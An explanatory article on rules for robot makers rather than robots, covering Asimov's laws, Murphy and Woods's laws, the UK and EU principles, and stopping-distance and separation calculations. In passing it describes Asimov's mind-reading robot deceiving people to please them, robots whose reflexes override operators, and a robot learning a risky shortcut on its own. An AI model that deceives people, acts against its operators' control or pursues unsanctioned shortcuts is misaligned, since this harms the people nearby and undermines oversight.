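# Safety rules for robot makers instead of robots: predictable behaviour, human override and fault reporting

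## Why engineers turned from rules for robots to rules for their makers

The best-known robot safety rules are the Three Laws of Robotics, which the American writer Isaac Asimov devised for his fiction in the early 1940s. They tell the robot how to behave. Many engineers and lawyers have since argued that the rules should instead apply to the people who design, sell and operate robots. Under their proposals, these people must make the robot's behaviour predictable, settle who controls it, and ensure that someone can stop, cancel or undo its actions. They must also build it to detect and report its own faults.

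Asimov published the First Law on its own in the story "Liar!" in May 1941 and all three together in "Runaround" in March 1942, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*. In paraphrase they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, nor let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break either of the other two.

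### The laws as a specification

A specification is a statement that a builder can build to and a tester can check. The First Law doesn't give a tester anything to measure, whereas a stopping distance can be calculated and tested. A hypothetical hospital delivery robot travels at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.2 s to react to an obstacle and brakes at 1.0 m/s². It covers 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2 m during the reaction time. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a further v²/2a = 0.5 m. The robot therefore needs 0.7 m and 1.2 s to stop, and a tester can confirm both figures with a tape measure and a stopwatch.

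Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated the stories as a thought experiment about a design and looked for where the design fails. He thought this worth doing because working roboticists had also absorbed the laws. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his interest in robotics to reading Asimov as a teenager.

The First Law fails in several ways. To obey it, a robot must recognise every human being. In one of the later novels, the characters realise that the law protects whomever the robot's designers have defined as human, so even in the fiction the makers decide what the law means. The robot also needs a definition of harm. One of Asimov's robots can read minds and counts hurt feelings as injury, so it tells people what they want to hear. Another is clearly right to snatch a small girl from the path of a tractor, but injures her slightly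 by knocking the breath out of her. As Clarke noted, the law provides no consistent way to weigh a likely minor harm to one person against an unlikely grave harm to another.

A rule against harming people also depends on the robot's foresight. In one story, a person has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and another robot serve it, and the drinker dies. Neither robot knew enough to recognise the murder plot. A character concludes that the law forbids only what the robot *knows* will injure someone, which is a much weaker protection.

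The clause about inaction also causes trouble, because there is no natural limit to the harms a robot might prevent. Clarke recounts a story in which robots keep "rescuing" workers from short and relatively harmless exposures to radiation. Officials obtain robots without the clause, but such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing it was fast enough to catch the weight, and then be free to let it fall.

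To follow the Second Law, a robot must be able to tell an order from a passing remark and work out what the speaker meant. One of Asimov's robots, told to pull a bar "firmly", bends it and wrecks the control mechanism, because a firm pull for a robot is much stronger than one for a person. Deciding who may give orders is a harder problem. Under the law, an owner has no more standing than a passer-by, and any human can countermand any other. If a nurse sends a hospital robot to a ward with insulin and a visitor tells it to wait by the window, both orders come from humans, and neither looks dangerous to a robot that knows nothing about insulin. Clarke pointed out that an intruder could disable a robot security guard in the same way, by telling it to wait.

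Even ranking self-protection last is difficult. In "Runaround", a robot with an unusually strong drive to protect itself is given a weakly worded order to approach something dangerous. The two tendencies balance at a certain distance from the danger, so the robot circles it at that distance. A strict ranking would prevent the circling, but any careless instruction could then destroy an expensive machine.

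In a 2009 essay, Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, examined Asimov's laws of robotics and offered three replacements. They observed that engineers had known since the 1960s how to build "guarded motion", in which a person drives the robot but onboard software blocks moves such as a collision. Many expensive robots still lacked it. Murphy and Woods attributed this mainly to the price of the extra sensors, and to customers who were too confident that nothing unusual would happen.

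Clarke also tried to write down the unstated rules that the stories depend on, and his list grew to seven. One rule said that no robot may act unless the laws govern its actions, and another that no robot may help to build a robot exempt from them. Somebody would also have to audit every machine for compliance, and he doubted that anyone could devise an adequate test for a complex system in a hostile environment. He concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain a robot's behaviour.

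Clarke's conclusion goes further than his evidence. Asimov needed the laws to fail to make his plots work, so his stories show how such laws could go wrong but not how often they would. A speed limit is also a rule, and a governor on the motor enforces it quite well. Clarke's cases are evidence against rules whose key words ("human", "harm", "order") the robot has to interpret for itself.

### What better vision and language have changed

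Better vision systems and large language models have weakened some of the 2009 criticism. Murphy and Woods wrote that robots could not infallibly recognise humans, perceive their intentions or reliably interpret a scene. At the time, commercial face-recognition packages performed poorly even when a person stood in a fixed position, and many robots that "recognised" people were really responding to heat or movement. Open-ended conversation with a machine was not yet possible. A robot maker can now buy components that find people in an ordinary camera image and turn a spoken sentence into a plan.

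The word "infallibly" still matters. Suppose the hospital robot passes 500 people a day and its detector misses one person in 100,000 (both figures are invented). It then passes 182,500 people a year and misses one or two. Most of those misses will hurt nobody, and an engineer can plan for the rest, for instance with a bumper that cuts power to the wheels on contact. The First Law permits no injuries, so it gives the engineer no target rate to design for.

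Language models have helped more with the Second Law, but only with the half that concerns understanding orders. A robot that understands the visitor's request perfectly still has no reason to rank it below the nurse's unless someone has told it who holds which role. Fluency also doesn't remove ambiguity in the order itself. In *Principles of Robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) asked how a robot could obey all human orders when people themselves get confused about what instructions mean.

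Even a robot with perfect perception and understanding would still face a conflict of values. An elderly person whom a robot assists at home may want to take a risk, such as climbing the stairs alone, but the First Law requires the robot to prevent harm. The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* accepts the laws as suitable ethics for a robot whose main goal is to keep the person safe, but defends people's freedom to harm themselves.

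### Who answers for the robot

Murphy and Woods saw the First Law's biggest problem as making the robot responsible for safety. Legally, a robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. After an accident, people look for whoever set the robot up wrongly, gave it the wrong instruction or failed to stop it in time.

Murphy and Woods backed this with an account of what accountability involves. People who make decisions expect that others may ask them to explain themselves, and a poor explanation has consequences for them. A robot would have to give the explanation and bear the consequences itself. The explanation now seems less far-fetched, because a robot with a present-day language model can produce a fluent account of why it turned left. But the robot owns nothing and has no licence or job to lose, and if a court fined it, its owner would in effect pay. Murphy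 and Woods allowed that legislators might some day give robots a legal status like that of a corporation, though somebody would still have to provide the money.

Boden and colleagues took the same position. They were a group of eighteen or so… 

counting the facilitators and research-council staff, and they met in September 2010 at a retreat held by two British research councils. They called Asimov's laws "fictional devices" and doubted that a robot could know every way in which a person might come to harm. But the objection they ranked highest was that the laws treat robots as if they were people, when the humans who design and use robots must be the subjects of any law. A robot, in their view, is a tool, if a very special one. They accordingly wrote five principles for designers, builders and users.

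Asimov's laws bind only robots, so no human can break them. For example, a hospital that knowingly sent out a delivery robot with a worn brake would not have broken any of them.

Murphy and Woods called the two outlooks *functional morality* and *operational morality*. Functional morality, an idea they took from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*, is the assumption that the robot itself can make moral decisions. Operational morality traces what a robot does to the decisions of the people who make, commission and handle it. If the hospital robot bruises a visitor at a blind corner, an investigator taking the functional view would examine the robot's choice there. One taking the operational view would ask who set the speed in that corridor at 1.0 m/s, who placed the sensor where it could not see round the corner, and who decided to run deliveries during visiting hours.

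Such an inquiry may well lead to several people, each with a reason to blame the others. Murphy and Woods remarked that manufacturers and organisations still commonly blame accidents on human error alone, even when the system was running autonomously. Asimov seldom had to deal with this problem because, as Clarke noted, the manufacturer in most of his stories keeps ownership of its robots, which makes responsibility easy to assign. Clarke found great uncertainty, gaps in protection, high costs and long delays in real jurisdictions, and he wanted legal responsibility assigned before anything went wrong.

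Rules inside the robot can still be useful. The accountability argument concerns who is responsible when a rule fails, not how well the rule works. Although the maker remains responsible for the result, it may choose to meet part of its duty with a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that the AI model driving the robot checks its proposed actions against.

Asimov's view was closer to the engineers' than his reputation suggests. In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, he wrote that a robot should meet safety standards "as any other machine should". In COMPUTE!'s *Isaac Asimov And The Three Laws* (1981), he called the laws obvious and applied them to every tool that people use. A tool should be safe, effective and durable, in that order. A knife, for example, has a handle so that people can hold it safely, a sharp edge so that it cuts, and tough material so that it doesn't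 snap or go blunt.

Read as rules for tools, Asimov's laws already apply to the maker, since a knife cannot fit its own handle. The inaction clause is an exception. It has no counterpart among ordinary tools, because nobody expects a knife to prevent injuries that it has no part in. But Asimov did not conclude, as the engineers did, that the rules should be written for makers instead of robots. When asked whether his laws would govern robots able to choose among courses of action, he said yes, and added sadly that human beings are not always rational.

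### The vocabulary of machine safety

Once the duty rests with people, they need terms they can apply before the robot moves. Three parties matter most. The *maker* is the company or person that designs or manufactures the robot, here the firm that sells the delivery robot. The *integrator* builds the robot into a complete installation, such as a factory cell. In the hospital, this is the contractor who connects the robot to the lifts and automatic doors. The *operator* is the organisation or person that runs the robot, here the hospital.

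ISO 12100, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2010), is the general standard on which more specialised machine-safety standards build. It defines the basic terms and sets out a procedure in which designers identify the hazards in each relevant phase of a machine's life, estimate and evaluate the risks, then reduce them. Designers, like robots, cannot foresee every harm, but they can list hazards in advance, let others check the list and extend it after an accident.

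A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as a moving arm, a hot surface or the delivery robot rolling towards someone. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines the word in the same way. *Harm* has a narrower meaning here than in Asimov. Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) quotes the ISO 12100 definition as "physical injury or damage to health", which does not cover the hurt feelings that worried Asimov's mind-reading robot. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The rolling robot is the same hazard at any hour, but the risk is higher when the corridor is full of people during visiting hours, and higher again if some of them are frail.

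A *fault* is a defect inside the robot that may not show in its behaviour. A *failure* means that the robot, or a part of it, no longer does what its specification says. If one segment of the delivery robot's distance sensor stops working, the robot has a fault but may run normally for weeks until someone stands in the blind segment. If wear halves the brake's deceleration to 0.5 m/s², below its specification, the brake has failed, and the stopping distance grows from 0.7 m to 1.2 m. A software bug is a fault that has been there all along and produces a failure when certain input data activate it, according to the ISO text in *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary.

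A *safety function* is a function whose failure would immediately raise the risk. Stopping when a person comes close is a safety function of the delivery robot, unlike the chime that announces a delivery. The *safe state* is the condition the robot is meant to enter when something goes wrong. For the delivery robot, this is usually standing still with the brake on. But a robot standing in a lift doorway or in front of a fire exit is an obstruction, so the designers may have to specify that it first moves slowly out of the way.

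## The main proposals and what they ask of makers and operators

Each of the main proposals covers only some of the four requirements: predictable behaviour, a clear controller, a way to stop or undo actions, and fault reporting. South Korea started work on an ethics charter in 2007. Murphy and Woods published their three laws in 2009, the British group drafted its five principles in 2010, and the European Parliament attached a charter to a resolution in 2017.

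### Murphy and Woods's three laws

The first law bars people from deploying a robot unless the "human–robot work system" meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The standard applies to the whole system, so a hospital that bought a well-built delivery robot would also have to train the porters who load it and plan what they do when it breaks down.

Murphy and Woods wanted more than the legal minimum because one accident can end a whole branch of robotics research, even when the operators aren't legally to blame. They also thought mobile roboticists had bad habits. Some research groups preferred to go ahead without permission and ask for forgiveness afterwards. In 1995, for example, a Carnegie Mellon University team set out to drive a car autonomously from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without all the necessary permissions, and ran into trouble over it in Kansas.

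Lost radio contact is a good example of what the law would require. Nobody can predict exactly where a wireless signal will drop out, but in 2009 robots still did not routinely return home when they lost the signal or stop when they lost satellite positioning. Murphy and Woods argued that designers can be almost certain some disturbance will come, even if they cannot foresee which one, and must design for it. They also wanted every robot to carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box, and every team to have a safety plan and emergency checklists. They cited medical-device makers as a model because these firms carry out failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each component could fail and what the consequences would be.

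The law is only as precise as the standards it refers to. If a professional standard sets a top speed for robots near people, the hospital can check its robot against that figure. Where no standard exists yet, the requirement to meet the "highest" standards gives the hospital nothing to check against. Murphy and Woods suggested a rough test for such cases, in which developers imagine what a group of experts from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, would write about the robot after an accident.

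Murphy and Woods's second law reads: "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles." Under Asimov's Second Law, anything a human tells a robot is an order. Murphy and Woods thought a robot's response should depend on its relationship to the person. It might ignore a hacker, and ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request. On the hospital ward, this would allow the nurse, but not the visitor, to redirect the insulin.

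The law also covers manners. Murphy and Woods asked whether a robot in a hospital corridor should merely avoid hitting people or also acknowledge them, for instance with a nod of its camera. They thought such responsiveness might be more important than autonomy, but admitted that it would take a lot of research. A robot has to work out each person's role before it can respond appropriately.

The third law gives the robot enough autonomy to protect itself, provided it can pass control smoothly to others. The argument for self-protection came from bomb-disposal and military robots, whose designers left all safety to a remote operator. The operator works through a poor interface with a time delay, and may be tired or stressed. Murphy and Woods compared this to an astronaut on another planet having to ask mission control for permission to duck.

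A robot with reflexes will sometimes act before its operator does, or against the operator's wishes. Designers must therefore identify in advance the situations in which control should change hands. They may even decide that the human should not have final control. Some aircraft software already blocks pilot commands that would exceed the aircraft's safe limits, because the pilot would have too little time to correct a mistake. Murphy and Woods noted the irony that a more autonomous robot needs more sophisticated coordination with people.

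Two of the three laws still have "a robot" as their grammatical subject, but in practice designers have to carry out those laws too, because a robot cannot give itself reflexes or decide which roles to recognise.

### The UK principles

The British principles began as three rules that Lilian Edwards, a technology lawyer, scribbled on the back of an envelope at the 2010 retreat. Edwards (2010), in *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists*, published them on her blog that same week. She credited the roboticist Alan Winfield with the idea of writing laws for roboticists instead of robots. A smaller group, including Winfield and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, then added rules on transparency and on naming a responsible person. In paraphrase, the five published rules are:

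1. Nobody should design a robot solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy, as far as is practicable.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should use processes that assure safety and security.
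4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and should make the robot's machine nature transparent.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The first rule originally covered robots designed "to kill". A reader of Edwards's blog pointed out that this would outlaw automated abattoirs, and the published version specifies humans. The exception for national security was a compromise. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalled that most of the participants had pacifist sympathies, but armed forces were already using robots as weapons. The group became convinced that the document would lose much of its influence if it opened with a rule everyone knew to be false.

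Boden and colleagues illustrated the second rule with a robot that watches a vulnerable patient day and night and sends the data to a hospital. Its designers have to weigh the medical benefit against the patient's privacy, keep the data only for a limited time, and consider features such as an off-switch. Owners also have duties. For instance, a parent who buys a robot to play with a child may have to supervise the play.

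Under the third rule, robots should meet the kind of tests and standards that already apply to toys and household appliances, and be protected against hacking. Edwards's draft allowed robots "a reasonable capacity to safeguard their integrity", but the group deleted the phrase because it did not want anyone to arm a robot to defend itself, for example with a built-in taser. Boden and colleagues acknowledged that this goes further than existing law. It doesn't conflict with Murphy and Woods's third law, which is about reflexes such as stopping at the top of a staircase.

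The fourth rule exists because people easily become attached to machines. A manufacturer could claim that a companion robot has needs, and charge the family for meeting them. Bryson imagined an owner hiring a house-sitter so that the robot wouldn't be lonely. Some roboticists objected that a robot can comfort lonely people only by deceiving them a little. Bryson thought that experiments could settle the question, and doubted that they would prove the objectors right, since people become emotionally involved with fictional characters and with objects that plainly have no mind.

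The fifth rule treats robots like cars rather than pets. The UK keeps a register of who is responsible for each car but doesn't require cat or dog owners to register, and Boden and colleagues preferred the car model. One of their suggestions was a searchable online licence recording the robot's maker and whoever acquired it. Someone injured by a hospital's delivery robot could then look up the hospital and the manufacturer.

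The group intended the rules to inform debate, not as rigid laws. The rules gained some standing in 2016, when the British Standards Institution incorporated them into BS 8611, its guide to the ethical design of robots.

### The European Parliament's charter

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, states that Asimov's laws must be regarded as directed at designers, producers and operators, because the laws cannot be converted into machine code. An annexed Charter on Robotics has four parts: a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, a "licence" for designers and a "licence" for users. The licences are lists of instructions, most of which begin "You should", rather than permits.

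The designers' licence contains the most engineering. Designers should:

- build in obvious kill switches, as far as these are consistent with reasonable design objectives;
- ensure that the robot's behaviour is predictable, and analyse the predictability of the robot and its users together, allowing for misunderstandings and for failures on either side;
- make it possible to reconstruct the steps by which the robot reached a decision, with tracing tools suited to experts, operators and ordinary users;
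- obtain a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing the robot in a real environment.

The engineers' code adds reversibility, meaning that users can undo what the robot has done. It also tells engineers to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. Under a separate licence for users, they may expect a robot to perform the tasks its makers explicitly designed it for. They must accept that its perception and movement have limits, and they may not turn it into a weapon.

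The charter gives designers few figures here. It does not specify whether the delivery robot's kill switch must stop it within 0.7 m or 7 m, or whether a patient in a wheelchair must be able to reach the button. The qualification about "reasonable design objectives" also leaves designers to judge when a kill switch would be inconvenient.

The charter, too, includes rules for robots as well as for people. Its code of conduct treats humans as the responsible agents, but two of its four basic principles are that robots should act in the best interests of humans and should not harm a human. The rule against harm is close to the first half of Asimov's First Law, and an engineer who tried to apply it would have the same difficulties with the word "harm".

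The code is voluntary, so engineers could ignore it without breaking any law. The Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a directive on robots that took the charter into account. The duties that now bind makers in the EU come from separate legislation.

### The South Korean charter

South Korea's project was the earliest and probably the most widely reported. According to AFP (2007), the planned charter was meant to keep humans in control of robots, prevent illegal use, protect the data robots acquire and make robots easy to identify and trace. Dawn's *S Korea on way to becoming full fledged robot producer* described a team of 12 scientists, doctors, psychologists and robot developers led by Kim Dae-won, a professor at Myongji University, with publication due by the end of the year.

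The *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) defines the charter as a code of conduct for people involved in developing, manufacturing and using intelligent robots. The charter is meant to prevent harmful effects "such as destruction of social order" and to improve people's quality of life. By contrast, Reuters reported that the charter would probably follow Asimov's three laws, which would have made it a set of rules for robots.

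Under Article 18 of the Act, the government "may" enact and promulgate the charter but does not have to. A ministry produced a draft in 2007, and researchers were still presenting a revised version at a conference in 2019. Article 18 remains in the October 2025 text of the Act (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2025). The enforcement decree (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2024) also provides for a robot ethics advisory committee and has an article on what the charter should contain.

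A manager at the robot manufacturers' association complained to AFP in 2007 that the industry needed "practical guidelines, not a broad, non-binding declaration". Lawmakers eventually moved in that direction, but only for one class of robot. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment bill for the Intelligent Robot Development and Distribution Promotion Act*, an amendment in force since 17 November 2023 sets operating conditions for outdoor mobile robots used in work such as delivery and surveillance. The Act now has a chapter on safety certification for these robots, which includes rules for revoking certificates and an obligation to buy insurance.

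### How the proposals compare

The table compares each proposal with the four requirements. The South Korean row is based on the aims AFP reported in 2007 and on the later statute.

| Proposal | Who is addressed | Predictable behaviour | Control authority | Stopping, cancelling or undoing | Detecting and reporting faults | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and Woods's laws | People who develop and deploy robots | Not named, but designers must plan for disturbances | Yes: responses by role, smooth transfer of control | Partly: automatic stop when positioning fails | Partly: an onboard recorder | Nothing |
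| UK principles (Boden and colleagues) | Designers, builders, sellers and users | Not named | No: a named responsible person, but no rule on who may command | Off-switches, as an example | No | Nothing in the principles themselves |
| Charter on Robotics (European Parliament) | Engineers, ethics committees, designers and users | Yes | No rule on which human commands | Yes: kill switches and reversibility | Partly: engineers disclose dangers, tools trace decisions | Nothing; the code is voluntary |
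| South Korean charter (*Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act*) | Developers, manufacturers and users | Not among the 2007 aims | Human control, in general terms | Not among the 2007 aims | Not among the 2007 aims, which did include tracing robots | The charter is optional; the Act's rules for outdoor robots bind |

Murphy and Woods went furthest on control authority. The European Parliament insisted in the resolution itself that humans must have control over intelligent machines at all times, but this doesn't settle whether the delivery robot should obey the nurse or the visitor, since both are human.

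The proposals are weakest on fault reporting. Suppose one segment of the delivery robot's distance sensor has stopped working. Murphy and Woods's recorder would help investigators after a collision, and the charter would oblige an engineer who knew of the danger to disclose it. Neither would warn the porter who sends the robot out, because neither requires the robot to test its own sensor and report the result.

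### Disputes over the UK principles

The UK principles mix legal and ethical duties without marking which is which, so a designer reading the five rules can't tell how different the consequences of breaking them are. The third rule largely repeats what consumer law already requires, while the ban on armed self-defence goes beyond the law. A company that sells a dangerous robot may end up in court, but one that gives a robot a sad voice for when patients send it away may break the fourth rule and face only criticism.

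One of Edwards's readers asked why the law couldn't just hold designers or owners liable for their robots and leave the rest to existing rules on contracts, injuries and human rights. Edwards agreed that her three rules added nothing to the law, though she thought the two later ones added a little. She had written her three as a blueprint for designers and users and, above all, to reassure the public. Bryson likewise said the overall goal was to make clear that responsibility for a robot is the same as for any other manufactured object, so existing law should be adequate. These aims explain why the rules overlap with the law, but not why the group left the overlap unmarked when a short note under each rule would have been enough.

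Bryson also defended the principles as policy, which she divided into three components. The *allocative* component decides which problems deserve time and money. Here, the research council feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The *distributive* component moves resources or power from some people to others. The group stated that robots are not responsible parties and that nobody should deceive users about them. This took attention away from researchers who had made sensational claims, and the council knew it would anger some of its own grant-holders. The *stabilising* component keeps people from undoing a policy too easily. Bryson compared the principles to a constitution and argued that only a process with at least as much investment from government and experts should replace them. None of the authors she had talked to was entirely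 happy with the final text, but all respected how they had reached it.

Her argument is a good reason to keep a shared text instead of rewriting it every year, but it does little to show whether the rules are the right ones. The aim of calming the public may also have led the group to favour rules that sound reassuring over rules that a robot could be tested against. The fifth rule is the easiest to check, since it only requires seeing whether a register names someone responsible for the robot. It has also remained relevant. Bryson noted that the group had foreseen the problem of drones with no identifiable owner, and that some countries were introducing the kind of mandatory licensing it recommended.

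Paula Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, argued that the principles leave "safety" unspecified, and that what counts as safe depends on the task. For example, someone going to a picnic on a hot day might wear swimwear and sunscreen and feel well prepared. But if the picnic turns out to be a televised diplomatic event in the White House Rose Garden, they have prepared for the wrong danger.

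Her main example is a robot that helps elderly hospital patients to drink. Dehydration is common and serious on wards, and the robot treats it perfectly, without spilling, scalding anyone or giving them too much. But patients who drink more also need the toilet more often. Some fall on the way. Others wet the bed, so staff fit catheters, and some of these patients become permanently incontinent. They may then need specialist accommodation, which delays their discharge and keeps beds occupied.

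Bryson's standard does not cover this case, because the drinking aid works to specification, and she held that a robot's manufacturer should have exactly as much responsibility for that as the manufacturer of a car or a power tool. Boddington wanted makers to test robots on real wards and discuss such effects with the staff. She also wanted "safety" to include the protection of social and moral values, such as treating patients with dignity. The second demand is much harder to turn into a test, but her example doesn't depend on it, because a broken hip is physical harm under the ordinary engineering definition. The designers would miss it only if they looked for hazards in the robot and not in the ward.

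Boddington conceded that modest aims might be enough if the principles were meant only to assure people that robots would bring no added dangers. The drinking aid shows that the principles could fail to provide even that assurance.

Robots that learn make responsibility harder to assign. Suppose the delivery robot learns over several months that cutting a corner near the pharmacy saves four seconds, and then hits a patient there. Neither the maker nor the hospital told it to take the shortcut. Edwards asked whether a manufacturer is negligent if it could not reasonably foresee what its robots would do after a few months in use. One of her readers described a harder case, in which the designer could not have predicted how the robot would be used and the user could not have known that this use was outside the design. The reader concluded that either nobody is morally responsible or people will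 start to treat the robot as responsible.

The EU's 1985 directive on defective products required an injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. The European Parliament doubted that this would work for a robot that learns from its own experience. The possible remedies it listed included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, the legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots.

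Boden and colleagues rejected any such transfer of responsibility. They wrote that when a robot breaks the law, one or more humans are always legally and morally responsible, and that designer and user may share that responsibility. Murphy and Woods had similarly argued that designers cannot excuse themselves by calling an accident unpredictable. Edwards thought the law already had adequate models, including the rules on liability for animals, although the results might need adjusting. Under those rules, a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even if nobody trained the dog to bite.

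Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate compensation from blame. A law can require the hospital or the maker to insure the robot and pay the patient, whether or not anyone could have foreseen the shortcut. Blame depends on what people could have known, and in the reader's harder case perhaps nobody deserves any. Boden and colleagues therefore claimed too much when they wrote that a human is always *morally* responsible. But the robot isn't guilty just because no human is, and compensating the patient doesn't require giving robots legal status as electronic persons.

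Boddington also thought it might be unrealistic to identify just one responsible person. When a robot takes over part of a healthcare assistant's job, the assistant's responsibilities pass to other people or get overlooked, and what used to count as carelessness may look like an equipment problem. A register would give an injured patient somewhere to start, but the hospital would still have to decide who takes on each of the assistant's duties, including the unwritten ones.

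## Making a robot's behaviour predictable

A robot's behaviour can be predictable in the sense that engineers have bounded it, so they know the worst it can do even when they cannot tell what it will do next. It can also be predictable in the sense that people nearby know roughly what the robot is about to do. A tram is easy to anticipate because it follows rails, but it needs a long distance to stop. A delivery robot that never exceeds a slow walk but weaves from side to side has tight bounds and still confuses people in the corridor. Engineers can establish bounds by calculation and measurement, but only tests with people show whether a robot is easy to anticipate.

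### Limits on speed, force and workspace

The simplest bound is a cap on speed. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for makers and another for integrators. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares its 2011 and 2025 editions. In the new edition, speed limiting is a separate safety function, and "reduced speed" means at most 250 mm/s. At that speed the hospital's delivery robot would stop within about 8 cm, compared with 70 cm at its usual 1.0 m/s.

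Integrators can also restrict where a robot moves. They may fit a mechanical stop to an arm's joint or set a limit in software, and a delivery robot's map can mark the top of a staircase as out of bounds. A software limit is easier to change than a mechanical stop, whether deliberately or by mistake. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires checksums for safety settings and protection against unauthorised changes.

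Where contact is likely, designers limit how hard the robot can hit. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with people, lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. It distinguishes clamping, in which the robot traps a body part against something, from a bump that lets the person recoil.

A force limit also implies a speed limit, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains. The calculation treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k. If the force must stay below F, the collision may transfer at most F²/2k of energy. The top speed at contact is then F/√(μk), where μ is the product of the effective masses of the robot and the body part, divided by their sum. Suppose that F is 200 N, k is 50,000 N/m and each mass is 60 kg (invented figures). Then μ is 30 kg and the top speed is 0.16 m/s. Padding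 that cut the stiffness to a quarter would double the top speed to 0.33 m/s.

A robot arm that is harmless holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a screwdriver. The 2025 edition therefore drops the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the whole application, including the workpiece and the task program. Integrators have to measure contact forces and pressures, so the maker's data sheet for the bare arm isn't enough.

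### The separation distance

A robot that moves faster than these contact limits allow has to avoid touching people in the first place. It must stay far enough away to stop before anyone reaches it. Standards writers call this *speed and separation monitoring*. For a person who walks at a steady speed and a robot that brakes evenly, the required distance is:

S = u(t + v/a) + vt + v²/2a + m

Here u is the person's speed towards the robot, v is the robot's speed, t is its reaction time, a is its deceleration and m is a margin. The first term is the distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. The next two terms make up the robot's own stopping distance. For the delivery robot, with its reaction time of 0.2 s and deceleration of 1.0 m/s², a person approaching at 1.6 m/s and a margin of 0.2 m give these figures:

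| Robot's speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel while reacting | Robot's travel while braking | Margin | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92 m | 0.20 m | 0.50 m | 0.20 m | 2.82 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m | 0.10 m | 0.125 m | 0.20 m | 1.545 m |

The robot therefore needs about 2.8 m at its normal speed and about 1.5 m at half speed. Most of that is the distance the person walks before the robot stops. If the hospital fitted a brake twice as strong, the distance needed at 1.0 m/s would fall by 1.05 m, to 1.77 m. The person would have less time to walk, which accounts for 0.8 m of the reduction.

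The formula in ISO/TS 15066 has the same structure but also allows for speeds that change during the stop. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) lists the three parts of the formula's margin. These are the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or foot can get into the monitored area before the sensor registers it, and the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. For flat sensing fields such as light curtains, the paper cites the rule that the intrusion distance in millimetres is 8(d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the sensor reliably detects. If d is 40, the intrusion distance is 208 mm, which alone exceeds the delivery robot's whole margin.

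The walking speed is also an assumption when the system can't measure how fast someone is moving. Bricher and Müller use 1.6 m/s at distances above 0.5 m and 2.0 m/s at shorter distances, since people can reach faster than they walk. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, also uses 1.6 m/s for sensors that monitor a three-dimensional zone.

Hartmann and colleagues reported that the formulas moved from the technical specification into Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025. The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) marks this annex as normative, so an integrator who claims to meet the standard has to follow it. The limits on contact force are in Annex M, which is only informative. According to ISO, the standard excludes robots that travel on mobile platforms and places open to the public, and Hartmann and colleagues add medical uses to the list. All three exclusions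 apply to a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. Its maker can still use the arithmetic, because people and brakes behave the same way there as in factories.

The formula can also be solved for the highest safe speed at a given distance. With someone 2.0 m away, the delivery robot may travel at 0.69 m/s. At 1.0 m the limit is 0.25 m/s, and within 0.52 m the robot must already have stopped. The same calculation applies at a blind corner. If the robot's sensor can detect people only 1.5 m ahead, it must slow to just under 0.5 m/s before it reaches the corner, whether or not anybody is coming.

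### Bounding a learned controller

Engineers can check these limits fairly easily when they can read the program that controls the robot. Many newer robots instead use a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. Nobody can prove from its parameters that it will never drive at a patient, but engineers can leave the model unchanged and restrict which of its commands reach the motors.

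One method is the *simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A monitor switches from the complex controller to the simple one when the system reaches a set limit. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the well-tried control laws of the 747.

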